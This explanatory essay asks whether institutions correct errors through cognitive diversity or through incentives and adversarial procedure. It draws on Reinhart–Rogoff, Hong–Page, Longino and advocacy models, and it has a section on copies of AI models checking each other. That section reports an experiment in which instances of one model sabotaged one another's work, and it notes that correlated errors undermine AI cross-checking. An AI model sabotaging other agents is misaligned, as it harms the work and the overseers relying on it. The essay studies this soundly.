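# Cognitive diversity or adversarial incentives: what makes institutions correct their errors

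## What the dispute is about and why AI copies raise it

People working in courts, markets, audit firms and the sciences catch mistakes that each of them would miss alone, but the reason is disputed. One explanation is cognitive diversity, meaning differences between people, or between AI models, in their prior beliefs and in how they search and reason. This is distinct from demographic diversity. A rival explanation is incentives, meaning anything that rewards or penalises a person for finding, reporting or hiding an error, whether through money, credit, reputation, punishment or winning a case. Competition creates incentives, as does accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgement or conduct to others who can reward or punish. So does adversarial procedure, in which parties rewarded for opposite outcomes argue before a human or AI judge, who decides which side wins.

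The question used to concern only human institutions, but it now also applies to AI because companies run many copies of one model at once and rely on them to check each other's work.

### The Reinhart–Rogoff correction

In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper reporting that economic growth drops sharply once a country's public debt passes 90% of its yearly output. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the threshold when they argued for spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose the paper for a class assignment to reproduce a published result, but he could not reproduce it. According to BBC News' *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon*, he and his teachers assumed that the mistake was his. One of the teachers, Robert Pollin, told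 Krudy (2013), in *How a student took on eminent economists on debt issue*, that he pushed Herndon for about a month before conceding the point. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, and he saw that a key average included only 15 of the 20 countries.

In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put average growth above the threshold at 2.2% a year, compared with −0.1% in the original paper. The spreadsheet error explained less of this difference than the missing years of data and the weighting, which counted one bad year in New Zealand as much as nearly two decades in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet correction, denied leaving data out selectively, and maintained that their central message stood.

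Both differing views and incentives could explain this correction. The UMass Amherst Economics Department advertises its research as heterodox, that is, outside the profession's mainstream, and Herndon had doubted the finding before he did any calculations. In an essay from the Washington think tank CEPR (2013), a writer who disclosed having friends in the department said it was no accident that the correction came from there. But the writer also pointed to an incentive, arguing that economists at Amherst had less to lose from a public challenge because they cared less about their standing among the field's leading figures. There were other incentives too. The assignment gave a student a reason to do the dull work of replication, and overturning a famous result can earn a young economist a reputation.

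The spreadsheet error favours the incentive reading. Noticing five missing countries didn't take an unusual mind once the file was open, but few people had a reason to ask for the file. The weighting is less clear-cut because it was a choice of method, and an economist from another tradition may well be quicker to find such a choice odd. In Krudy's account, Herndon expected the published numbers to hold up, and had planned to accept them and then dispute whether debt caused the slow growth. So his different outlook gave him a motive to examine the paper but didn't point him to the error. This could support a third explanation, in which disagreement matters because it makes people willing to investigate.

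Herndon had the outlook, the assignment and the disagreement, so a single case like his can't show which of them he needed.

### Why checkers miss things

A checker may not look hard enough. Most readers of *Growth in a Time of Debt* had no reason to recalculate its averages and trusted them.

A checker may also see the error and keep quiet. Auditors are the standard example, because the client whose books they inspect also pays them. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. By this definition, an auditor who finds breaches but never reports them scores as badly as one who never finds any.

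Finally, a checker may be unable to see the error, however hard they look. A group has a shared blind spot when this is true of every member because they all reason alike.

Each explanation therefore seems to account for a different kind of error. Rewards and penalties make people look harder and speak up, but they cannot help someone who lacks the concept or method that would reveal the mistake. For that, the group needs somebody who thinks differently. The dispute is over whether the two kinds of error are really so separate, and how common each one is. A defender of incentives can say that true blind spots are rare and that most apparent blindness is lack of effort, since people who are paid enough will learn a new method or hire someone who knows it. A defender of diversity can answer that effort follows habit, so like-minded people under pressure will search the same places more thoroughly.

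### An illustration in numbers

Suppose that n people check a piece of work and that the error gets corrected if any one of them finds and reports it. Let s be the share of errors in everyone's blind spot, and d the chance that a single checker finds and reports any other error. If the checkers work separately, the chance that an error survives is

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^n

Blind-spot errors always survive, so s is a separate term. The remaining errors, a share of 1 − s, survive only when all n checkers fail. The parameter d combines the chance of finding a visible error with the chance of reporting it. For example, a d of 0.3 could describe an auditor who finds half of the visible errors and reports three fifths of those.

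The values below are made up, purely to show how the two quantities behave.

| Chance that an error survives | 1 checker | 5 checkers | 10 checkers | 50 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: s = 0.10, d = 0.3 | 73% | 25% | 13% | 10% |
| Better incentives: s = 0.10, d = 0.6 | 46% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Smaller blind spot: s = 0.02, d = 0.3 | 71% | 18% | 5% | 2% |

With five checkers, doubling d lowers the chance of a miss from 25% to 11%, while cutting the blind spot to a fifth of its size lowers it only to 18%. The two improvements help about equally with seven checkers, and beyond that shrinking the blind spot helps more. With fifty checkers, only s matters. A human institution that can afford a handful of reviewers is towards the left of the table, where effort and candour matter most, while anyone who can start another copy of an AI system at little cost is towards the right.

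Engineers worked out the general version of this for software. People commissioned several versions of one program in the old belief that two heads are better than one, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) put it in *Modelling software design diversity*. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens when separate teams write the versions and a majority vote settles the output. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. If that proportion varies from input to input, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the excess equals the variance of the proportion. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. The formula above covers the simplest case of unequal difficulty, in which everyone misses some errors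 and each checker misses the others with probability 1 − d. It requires only one checker to succeed, whereas Eckhardt and Lee required a majority.

Ignoring the inequality can make a group of checkers look far more reliable than it is. In the top row of the table, a single checker misses 73% of errors. An engineer who knew only that average and treated the checkers as independent would expect an error to get past five of them 21% of the time, which is close to the real figure. For fifty checkers, the same reasoning gives about one chance in seven million, when the real figure is one in ten. Eckhardt and Lee's result also counts against relying on variety alone. Their teams worked separately and could differ as much as programmers do, but they would still fail together wherever the problem itself was hard.

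The formula treats s and d as independent, but a single change may affect both. A reward may lead a checker to learn a new technique, and a newcomer with unusual views may see more errors but report fewer of them if colleagues make dissent unpleasant. The formula also counts only the errors that survive, so it leaves out sound work that an over-rewarded checker wrongly attacks.

Real checkers also affect each other's work. The political scientist Scott Sagan, writing about guards at nuclear sites, described three ways in which adding people can backfire. One fault may disable several guards at once; each guard may slacken because the others are there; and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) supported two of the three. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, argued that guards, unlike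 spare parts, affect each other's performance, and that the same holds wherever someone must decide how many people to put on a safety-critical task. In the formula, d can fall as n rises. If fifteen checkers each make a third of the effort, so that d drops from 0.3 to 0.1, they let through 29% of errors, more than the original five did. Coordination can also help, as when checkers divide the material between them to avoid duplicating work.

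### Copies of one AI system

Copies are instances of one AI model with the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds. They may differ in their instructions, the context they have read and what earns them reward. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that benefits from being staffed by copies, with almost no miscommunication and no employees pursuing their own ends at the firm's expense. He gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and adds that planning inside such a firm would still need an outside check from profits and losses.

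But copying a program also copies its faults. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if identical copies of ordinary software all face the same demand and it triggers a design fault, they all fail together. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* applies the point to AI agents and warns that a shared failure can look exactly like independent confirmation, since every copy returns the same confident answer. Current models do behave very much alike. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently gave a branch of their code the same name. A team of different models is the natural remedy, but perhaps a partial one, because different models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models correlated at about 0.77,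 compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they agreed 60% of the time. It is less certain how often this causes trouble in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

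The size of the blind spot that AI copies share depends on more than their identical weights. Littlewood and colleagues mention a line of fault-tolerant computers that ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. These computers survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only in particular circumstances and the two machines were rarely in the same state. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which programs that had just failed on an input received a slightly altered version of it. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Copies of an AI model that have read different documents may likewise escape some shared errors but not others.

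The usual account of human groups suggests that the similarity of AI copies is dangerous. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, for instance, lists several strengths of groups that depend on having members who differ: people make different suggestions, spot one another's wrong ones, and hold estimates whose random errors cancel out. If variety protects human institutions, a workforce of copies would lack that protection.

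If incentives did more than diversity to protect institutions from error, two opposite conclusions about AI copies are possible. The hopeful one is that copies lose little by being alike, because whoever runs them can set one to build a case and another to attack it, and reward each accordingly. The gloomy one is that copies lack those incentives. A scientist has a career to lose and an auditor has a licence, but it is not obvious what a copy stands to lose. Anthropic leans towards the second view. It argues that markets, courts and peer review change the incentives around what individuals communicate rather than making them better judges of truth, and that AI agents arrive with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". But the same research shows that copies can readily become opponents. When Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different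 language, they soon began sabotaging one another's work. Sabotage corrects nothing, so the experiment leaves open whether opposing instructions can also make copies look for errors.

The dispute has three positions. The diversity position holds that institutions correct errors because their members believe different things and reason in different ways, so one person sees what another cannot. The incentive position holds that competition, accountability and adversarial procedure correct errors by making it worthwhile for people to look for them and speak up, and that this would work even among people who think much alike. The disagreement position holds that people search hard when they think the other side is wrong, so genuine dissent, from someone who believes the argument, is worth more than assigned dissent, from a devil's advocate whose role requires it.

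## The case that differing minds correct errors

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page made an influential formal argument for the diversity position, using a model in which problem solvers who get stuck need someone who searches differently to move them on. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they also drew a bolder conclusion, that a team picked at random from a pool of capable people can beat a team of the best individuals in that pool.

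Hong and Page's model leaves out race, gender and age, and they warn that groups diverse in those ways often have more conflict and less trust.

### The model on a small ring

The possible solutions to a problem lie around a ring, and each has a value. Each problem solver has a short ordered list of step sizes. A solver with the list (1, 2) looks one point clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same two points clockwise from its current position, and keeps alternating until neither step leads to a higher value. A solver's ability is the average value it ends on across all starting points. In a team, one solver goes as far as it can, the next starts from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can improve on the result.

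Here is a ring of eight points, with values made up to bring out the effect.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 50 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

If each solver has two different steps chosen from 1, 2 and 3, there are six possible solvers. Working alone, they score as follows.

| Solver | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
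|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value reached | 93.75 | 92.5 | 85 | 85 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

The best solver, (1, 2), starts at point 1. Point 2 is lower, but point 3 is worth 60, so the solver moves there. Point 4 is lower, but point 5 is worth 90, so it moves again. From point 5 it can check only points 6 and 7, which are both lower, so it stops three points short of the best solution. The second-best solver, (2, 1), then takes over. It checks the same two points in the opposite order and stops as well.

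Replacing the second-best solver with (1, 3), one of the two worst, lets the team find the best solution. From point 5, (1, 3) checks point 6, which is lower, and then point 8, which is the best solution. Alone, (1, 3) would never have left the same starting point, point 1, because from there it can check only points 2 and 4, which are both lower.

Over all eight starting points, the two best solvers together average at most 93.75, no more than (1, 2) averages alone. Any pair that has all three steps between them reaches 100 from every starting point, even if both members are weak. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 have all three steps, so a pair picked at random averages about 97.

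This is because a team can get stuck only at a point where every member would get stuck. In the model, such a point represents a shared blind spot. The two best solvers both get stuck at point 5, and further searching by either of them would not get them off it.

### What the simulation found

Hong and Page ran the same contest on a ring of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver had three steps of up to 12 points, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. In a typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so they differed little in ability. The ten best averaged 87.1 alone and reached 93.2 as a team. Ten solvers picked at random averaged 85.6 alone but reached 94.7 as a team. Averages over 50 runs show the same pattern.

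| Set-up | Team of the best | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps of up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps of up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps of up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random team's lead is consistent but small. It shrinks when the teams grow to twenty, because a larger group of top performers includes more variety. Hong and Page attribute the lead to similarity among the top performers. On average, two members of the top ten had different steps in 71% of the positions on their lists, compared with 91% for two members of the random team. This measure of diversity is crude, because under it (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are completely different, although they get stuck at the same points.

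The solvers also have strengths that real checkers often lack. Each one searches as far as it can, shares its result freely, and agrees at once with the others about which of two solutions is better. The simulation therefore shows how much variety can add when effort and candour are already perfect, but not that variety matters more than incentives, because Hong and Page used solvers whose behaviour incentives could not improve.

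### From problem solvers to firms and democracies

Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and must choose between the top twenty and twenty picked at random. They argue that a person's value to a team depends on who is already in it, and that test scores may matter less than how differently the person thinks. In *Making the Difference*, Page used the same reasoning to argue that companies' spending on diversity makes business sense, because people's mental tools can achieve more together than separately.

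The political theorist Hélène Landemore applied the argument to democracy. In passages quoted in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023), she reasons that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking it will need. The easiest way to include the right people is therefore to include everyone. She concludes that a society decides better when its deliberation is more inclusive, and she recommends choosing representatives by lot. She thinks uninformed participants do little harm, since discussion filters out bad contributions and an extra participant will at most delay the outcome. According to *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018), people have typically read Hong and Page's result as support for democracy over government by experts.

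Philosophers of science add that diversity keeps unpopular ideas alive. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, give the example of peptic ulcers, which some researchers blamed on stomach acid and others on bacteria. Early studies favoured acid, an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on the bacterial hypothesis nearly ceased. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were to blame. Throughout those decades, anyone who found the cause of ulcers stood to gain a great deal, yet most of the field pursued the wrong hypothesis. But the case doesn't separate the effect of unusual minds from that of real disagreement, because the dissenters also believed that the majority was wrong. Singer and Garzino Demo think the benefits of diversity come from the structure of hard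 problems, not from anything specifically human, so they expect AI breakthroughs to come from teams of differing agents.

### How much the theorem proves

Hong and Page backed their simulation with a theorem about a finite set of solutions and a pool of solvers who never move to a worse one. They assume that no solver finds the best solution from every starting point, that for every other solution at least one solver would move on from it, and that a single solver has the highest average. They then draw solvers from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. Under these conditions, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better than the best N₁ of N randomly drawn solvers.

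In the proof, a large enough random team includes someone who can get past each sticking point, so it always finds the best solution. But if N is far larger than N₁, the top solver turns up so often that the best N₁ are all copies of it. Copies get stuck in the same places, so a team of them does no better than one copy alone, which by assumption sometimes fails.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagines a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly bring up all six. Ten thousand rolls will bring up the best solver more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty clones of it, whereas an employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with its best member, and the assumptions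 already guarantee that the pool does better.

Thompson also found that the theorem can fail when two solutions have exactly the same value, because solvers may move back and forth between them without improving. The theorem does not explain the simulation either, because it assumes that the whole pool never gets stuck below the highest point. On the simulation's ring of 2,000 points, usually no solver can reach the highest point from the second-highest, so the whole pool gets stuck at the second-highest.

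Romaniega removes the random draws. He shows in a few lines that all the solvers together must beat the best one alone, and argues that the probability theory in the original adds nothing about diversity or ability. The theorem compares clones of a single person with a group that will normally include that person, so it doesn't address an employer's question of whether to take the top twenty or a random twenty. Romaniega also objects to the assumption that a million Einsteins achieve no more than one, since real Einsteins would divide the work.

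These criticisms show that the theorem is not a sound guide to hiring, but Romaniega goes too far when he concludes that it requires more able solvers and not diversity. A solver who is worse on average but better at the points where others fail is what Page means by a diverse solver. One of Romaniega's own examples illustrates this. It has four solutions, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The best of its three solvers averages 12/16, and the other two average 11/16 each. Together the two weaker solvers average 13/16, although Romaniega writes that a group without the best solver cannot outperform that solver. They do better together because one can move from the worst solution to the next, and the other can move from there to the third.

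The clones are absurd as job applicants but less absurd as software. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm, told to paint a house, would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't. Copies of an AI model fall somewhere between the copied algorithm and the ten people.

Page responded in a statement that the American news site The College Fix printed below its article *Mathematicians refute oft-cited 'diversity trumps ability' study*. He said that he and Hong chose strong conditions because they wanted a case in which the random team always wins, and that there is probably a larger set of cases around it in which the random team usually wins. He admitted leaving out the assumption that no two solutions tie, but noted that ties have zero probability when values are random. He also accepted that one can construct conditions under which either diversity or ability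 wins.

This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, but it claims less than Page did in his 2007 book *The Difference*, where, as Thompson quotes him, he called the claim that diversity trumps ability "true, just as 1+1 = 2 is true". The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads the result in a similarly modest way. A track coach choosing a relay team should obviously pick the fastest runners, and people tend to generalise from such cases. In his view, Hong and Page showed that "pick the best individuals" is not true by definition for every task.

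### When a team of the best wins

Simulations might show when diversity beats ability, even if the theorem can't. In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the original experiment 1,000 times with teams of nine, and the random team beat the team of "best" solvers in 97.6% of the runs. But they doubted that the losing team consisted of experts. When they tested the same solvers on two different random rings, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.16, which meant that the "best" solvers had been lucky with one pattern of noise.

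Real expertise carries over from one problem to the next. Grim and colleagues modelled this by smoothing the rings so that neighbouring points had similar values. The correlation rose to 0.89 with the slightest smoothing and passed 0.96 with a little more. The team of the best began to win once the rings were moderately smooth, though only narrowly. At one setting it scored 0.760 against 0.756.

Random teams again beat teams of experts when Grim and colleagues let the solvers take longer steps, which gave them more ways to differ. As a rough rule, random teams won when the longest step was at least three times the smoothing factor, a number that sets the average gap between randomly assigned values. When everyone searched at once from the best point found so far, instead of taking turns, random teams did much better, and teams that mixed experts with random members beat both all-expert and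 all-random teams.

Thompson suggested that random teams win because randomness often helps algorithms, not because the teams are diverse. As evidence, she built teams with the highest possible diversity score and found that they did worse than the typical random team. But she used Hong and Page's score, which counts members as different even if they use the same steps in a different order. Grim and colleagues instead measured how much of the range of possible steps a team covered, which directly affects where it can get stuck. Their teams, whose members duplicated one another's steps as little as possible, beat random teams throughout. Their test is the better guide, and it suggests that teams do better when they cover more of the possible steps.

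*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

A simpler model avoids the clones. In *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, Geller and Misiurewicz give each person a strength between 0 and 1 in each of several skills. A problem is a set of skills that would help with it, and a strength is the chance that the skill brings progress. Suppose there are twenty skills, ten of which would help, and two people each have two skills at strength 0.5. Their formula gives the pair a 62% chance of success if both people have the same two skills, and 69% if they have four different skills between them. If they have the same two skills at strength 0.7, the chance is 71%. So a team can gain from either ability or diversity, and diversity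 mattered more on the harder problems in the cases that Geller and Misiurewicz compared.

They also adapted the model to defenders who must stop every line of an attack, and a wide spread of skills helped even more in that case. Checking a long piece of work is similar if a single missed error would ruin it.

All these models except the last assume that nobody ever makes a solution worse, which matters for Landemore's argument. In Romaniega's variant, which drops this assumption, two members who keep reversing each other's changes bring the discussion to a halt. He then compares a less varied team whose members never make a solution worse with a more varied team in which one member does so in a single situation. The less varied team always finds the best solution, but the more varied one sometimes doesn't. He claims no social significance for this result, but it shows how much Landemore's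 argument depends on her premise that discussion filters out bad contributions. Including everyone does little harm if discussion does this, but otherwise each extra person may bring a new error as easily as a new insight. Because this filtering is itself a kind of error correction, her argument assumes part of what it is meant to explain.

### Why averaged guesses are a different matter

Page's other well-known result concerns the average of several people's guesses. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ each person's guess and c the average guess. Then

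(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 130, their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The variance of their guesses is 400, so the squared error of their average guess, 110, is 100.

The identity always holds, but it is easy to misuse. Landemore wrote that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error as much as an extra unit of ability. Romaniega points out that the two can't be changed independently, because both depend on the same guesses. If the person who said 130 says 150 instead, the spread rises from 400 to 900, but the group's squared error also rises, from 100 to 400.

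Averaging combines guesses without checking them. Neither person in the example finds a mistake, learns anything or changes a guess, and if everyone guesses too high, the average is too high as well. To correct *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Herndon had to find the missing countries, and averaging its figures with his own would not have revealed them.

### Assumptions that a whole community shares

The philosopher Helen Longino argues for diversity without a formal model or theorem. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she starts from the premise that data alone never show which hypothesis they support, so scientists connect the two through background assumptions. Her best-known example concerns chipped stones from early human sites. Anthropologists who assumed that male hunting drove human evolution took the stones as evidence of hunting. Others, who gave the central role to women gathering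 food, took similar stones as evidence that people used tools to collect and prepare plants. Each reading made sense to those who held the assumption behind it.

A careful scientist can recheck the measurements and the reasoning, but is unlikely to question an assumption that seems too obvious to state. If everyone in the field holds it, colleagues who review the work will miss it too. Longino concludes that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that a community can expose its shared assumptions only if it includes, or listens to, people who don't hold them.

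This is the strongest argument for diversity, because it concerns errors that people would not find through rewards alone. A prize for finding mistakes in the hunting account would have led people to remeasure stones and correct dates. To win it for the deeper mistake, someone would first have had to doubt that the stones had anything to do with hunting. The argument also applies more widely than Hong and Page's model, in which all solvers agree on the value of every solution. In Longino's cases, people disagree about what the evidence supports, so an outsider's better answer may not look better to anyone else.

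A large enough prize might attract outsiders who don't share the assumption, but then it would work by bringing in different minds. Judges who share the assumption may also mistake a sound objection for a misunderstanding. After 1954, for example, a panel of ulcer specialists would probably have dismissed an entry about bacteria.

Longino's argument includes no estimate of how common such errors are, and it doesn't imply that more variety is always better. Variety helps only if people differ on the assumption that is wrong, and ten analysts with ten statistical methods may all take the same premise for granted. Besides the presence of an outsider, Longino requires recognised places to publish criticism, shared standards for judging it, a community that changes its views in response, and a fair hearing for people without status. People need some reason to follow these procedural rules, so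 even the best argument for differing minds relies partly on the institutions in which those people work.

The case for diversity therefore doesn't depend on the theorem or on the advice to pick teams at random. It still rests on the claim that a group cannot get past an error where all its members get stuck, and that working harder or adding people who think the same way will not help. How much this matters depends on the size of s, the share of errors in everyone's blind spot in the earlier formula. Researchers cannot get the value of s in real groups from a model and can only estimate it by changing who is in the group.

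## The case that incentives and procedure correct errors

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that the objectivity of science comes from public criticism, because scientists publish their work and others try to find fault with it. He thought it naive to rely on the impartiality of scientists, who are often partisan about their own ideas. He imagined a Robinson Crusoe who sets up a laboratory on his island and writes papers that happen to agree with the science of the day. Popper denied that this would be science, since Crusoe would have nobody to check his results or correct the prejudices from his own history.

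The example leaves open what kind of companion Crusoe needs. If a twin with the same education and habits landed on the island, a defender of diversity would expect him to share Crusoe's prejudices and miss the same errors. A defender of incentives would expect the twin to find many of Crusoe's errors if he gained something by it.

The philosopher David Hull explained where scientists get such a motive. In *Science as a Process* (1988), which draws on years of watching rival schools of biological classification, he argued that scientists want others to use their work and credit them for it. But they also build on colleagues' results, and a false result can undermine their own work, so they check the results they depend on. Hull thought this also explains why they punish faked data more severely than stolen credit, since faked data harms everyone who uses it and not just one victim. Rivals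 have a further motive to check, because a result that supports a competing school threatens their own. Scientists rarely refute their own favourite ideas, but Hull saw little harm in that as long as their opponents were willing to refute them.

Hull's argument concerns d in the earlier formula, the chance that a single checker finds and reports an error outside the shared blind spot. It requires scientists to have competing interests, but they may all reason in exactly the same way. It also implies that no one has a reason to check a result that suits every school or that nobody builds on.

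### Opponents who know the facts

Economists have worked out more exactly how two biased people can inform a third. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) assumes that people can hide evidence but can't forge it. A sophisticated decision-maker then draws conclusions from silence, while an unsophisticated one learns only what people choose to show, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains.

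A sophisticated decision-maker may need only one interested party to learn the truth. If a car dealer won't disclose a car's mileage, a sensible buyer assumes it is very high, so any dealer whose car has lower mileage than that has a reason to disclose it. This reasoning fails when the dealer may not know the mileage, because silence no longer proves the dealer is hiding something.

An unsophisticated decision-maker needs the parties to oppose each other. Suppose a judge would award £50,000 in damages before seeing any evidence. Of the four documents in the file, two justify raising the award, by £30,000 and £20,000, and two justify lowering it, by £10,000 and £25,000. If only the claimant supplies evidence, the judge sees the first two and awards £100,000. If the defendant has the same file, each party supplies only the documents that help its side, so the judge sees all four and awards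 £65,000. Although neither party wanted that figure, it is what someone who had read the whole file would award.

Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, describe the result as holding for two perfectly informed parties, and it depends heavily on that condition. If the defendant never found the £25,000 document, the claimant will withhold it and collect £90,000. Competition over disclosure also does not correct a blind spot that both parties share, because neither will produce a document whose importance it does not recognise.

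Iossa and Palumbo's own model shows how much hiding evidence can reduce the judge's chance of seeing proof when the parties are less well informed. Each party makes one search for proof of who is right. If the claimant is right, a defendant who finds the proof will hide it, so it reaches the judge only if the claimant finds it too. With a 50% chance of success per search, the judge sees the proof half the time. An honest investigator who makes two searches finds it 75% of the time. The gap closes as the chance of success approaches 100%, which is the case Milgrom and Roberts considered.

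This seems to favour the inquisitorial procedure, in which an official investigates and the parties play a smaller part. Yet Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1996) found adversarial procedure strictly better, even when an arbitrator who investigates alone is on average as well informed as the two parties. Iossa and Palumbo attribute the advantage to the decision-maker's ability to place the burden of proof on the better-informed side.

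Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose the claimant and defendant are equally likely to be right. A claimant who is right can prove it 80% of the time, but a defendant who is right can prove it only 20% of the time. When neither produces proof, the judge should find against the claimant, who would probably have had proof if the claim were good. The judge then decides correctly in 90% of cases. An investigator who finds proof half the time, whichever side is right, and otherwise guesses is correct in only 75%. Proof turns up equally often under both procedures, but in the first the judge also learns from its absence. An investigator whose chance of finding proof differed as much between the two sides could make the same inference, so the advantage depends on the parties knowing more about their own affairs than an outsider does.

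Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the inquisitorial investigator's neutrality and conclude that neither system dominates the other. In their model, the investigator averages all the evidence, while an adversarial court uses only the most favourable piece from each side. If five honest valuations of a damaged house are £40,000, £45,000, £50,000, £55,000 and £90,000, the investigator's average is £56,000. A court that hears only the lowest and highest and splits the difference gets £65,000, because the unusually high valuation counts for half the result instead of a fifth. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, quoted in Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (2002), made a similar complaint about real trials, where neutral information tends to get lost and "two narrow beams of light" illuminate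 the facts.

### Paying two people to pull in opposite directions

These models mostly assume that the parties already have the evidence or come across it by chance. In practice, somebody has to make the effort to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), the clearest statement of the incentive position, explains why an organisation would hire two partisans to do this when it could hire one impartial investigator.

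A decision-maker can adopt cause A, adopt cause B or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for either cause. If it turns up for only one, the decision-maker adopts that cause, and if it turns up for both or for neither, the status quo stays. The decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searches. Beniers and colleagues explain that the decision-maker also can't write a contract about evidence, because nobody else could verify it. Decisions are easy to verify, so pay has to depend on the decision.

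Suppose a search for evidence supporting either of two causes, A and B, has a 50% chance of success, and a single investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo. If the investigator searches only for evidence on A, the decision has a 50% chance of changing. If the investigator searches on both, the decision changes when exactly one search succeeds, and the chance of that is also 50% (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). The second search takes effort but doesn't raise the chance of a bonus, because evidence for B is as likely to cancel a success as to make up for a failure. So the investigator looks into one cause and stops. Whenever evidence for A turns up, the decision-maker adopts A, although half the time a second search would have found evidence for B too.

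Now suppose one advocate earns a bonus only if A wins, and another only if B wins. Each advocate wins by finding evidence when the other finds none. If both search, each has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, chance of winning, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. Searching therefore raises each advocate's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and a large enough bonus makes both search.

If a search succeeds with probability x, a second search changes the single investigator's chance of a bonus from x to 2x(1 − x). Searching raises an advocate's chance of a bonus by x(1 − x).

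| Chance that a search succeeds | Investigator's chance of a bonus, one search | Investigator's chance of a bonus, two searches | Advocate's gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 21 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 21 points |

When evidence is hard to find, the single investigator will make both searches only for a large bonus. If each search has a 30% chance of finding evidence, the second raises the investigator's chance of earning the bonus by 12 percentage points, to 42%. The bonus must therefore be at least 8.3 times the cost of a search, so the average payment is 3.5 times that cost for only two searches. Each advocate needs a bonus of only 4.8 times the cost of a search and earns it 21% of the time, so the average payment to the pair equals the cost of their two searches. When evidence is easy to find, the investigator won't search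 both sides for any bonus of this kind.

The improvement comes from paying the two advocates for different outcomes. Adding a second investigator isn't enough. If two investigators take one cause each but both earn a bonus for any change, they are in the same position as the single investigator, because at 50%, if one of them searches, the other gains nothing by searching too. The advocates can think alike, since the model gives them the same ability, costs and beliefs about the evidence.

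The example assumes that the investigator decides in advance how much to search. If the investigator can instead examine the causes one at a time, they will turn to the second only if they find no evidence for the first. They search more this way, but never when the extra search could correct a mistake, because counter-evidence matters only when there is evidence to counter.

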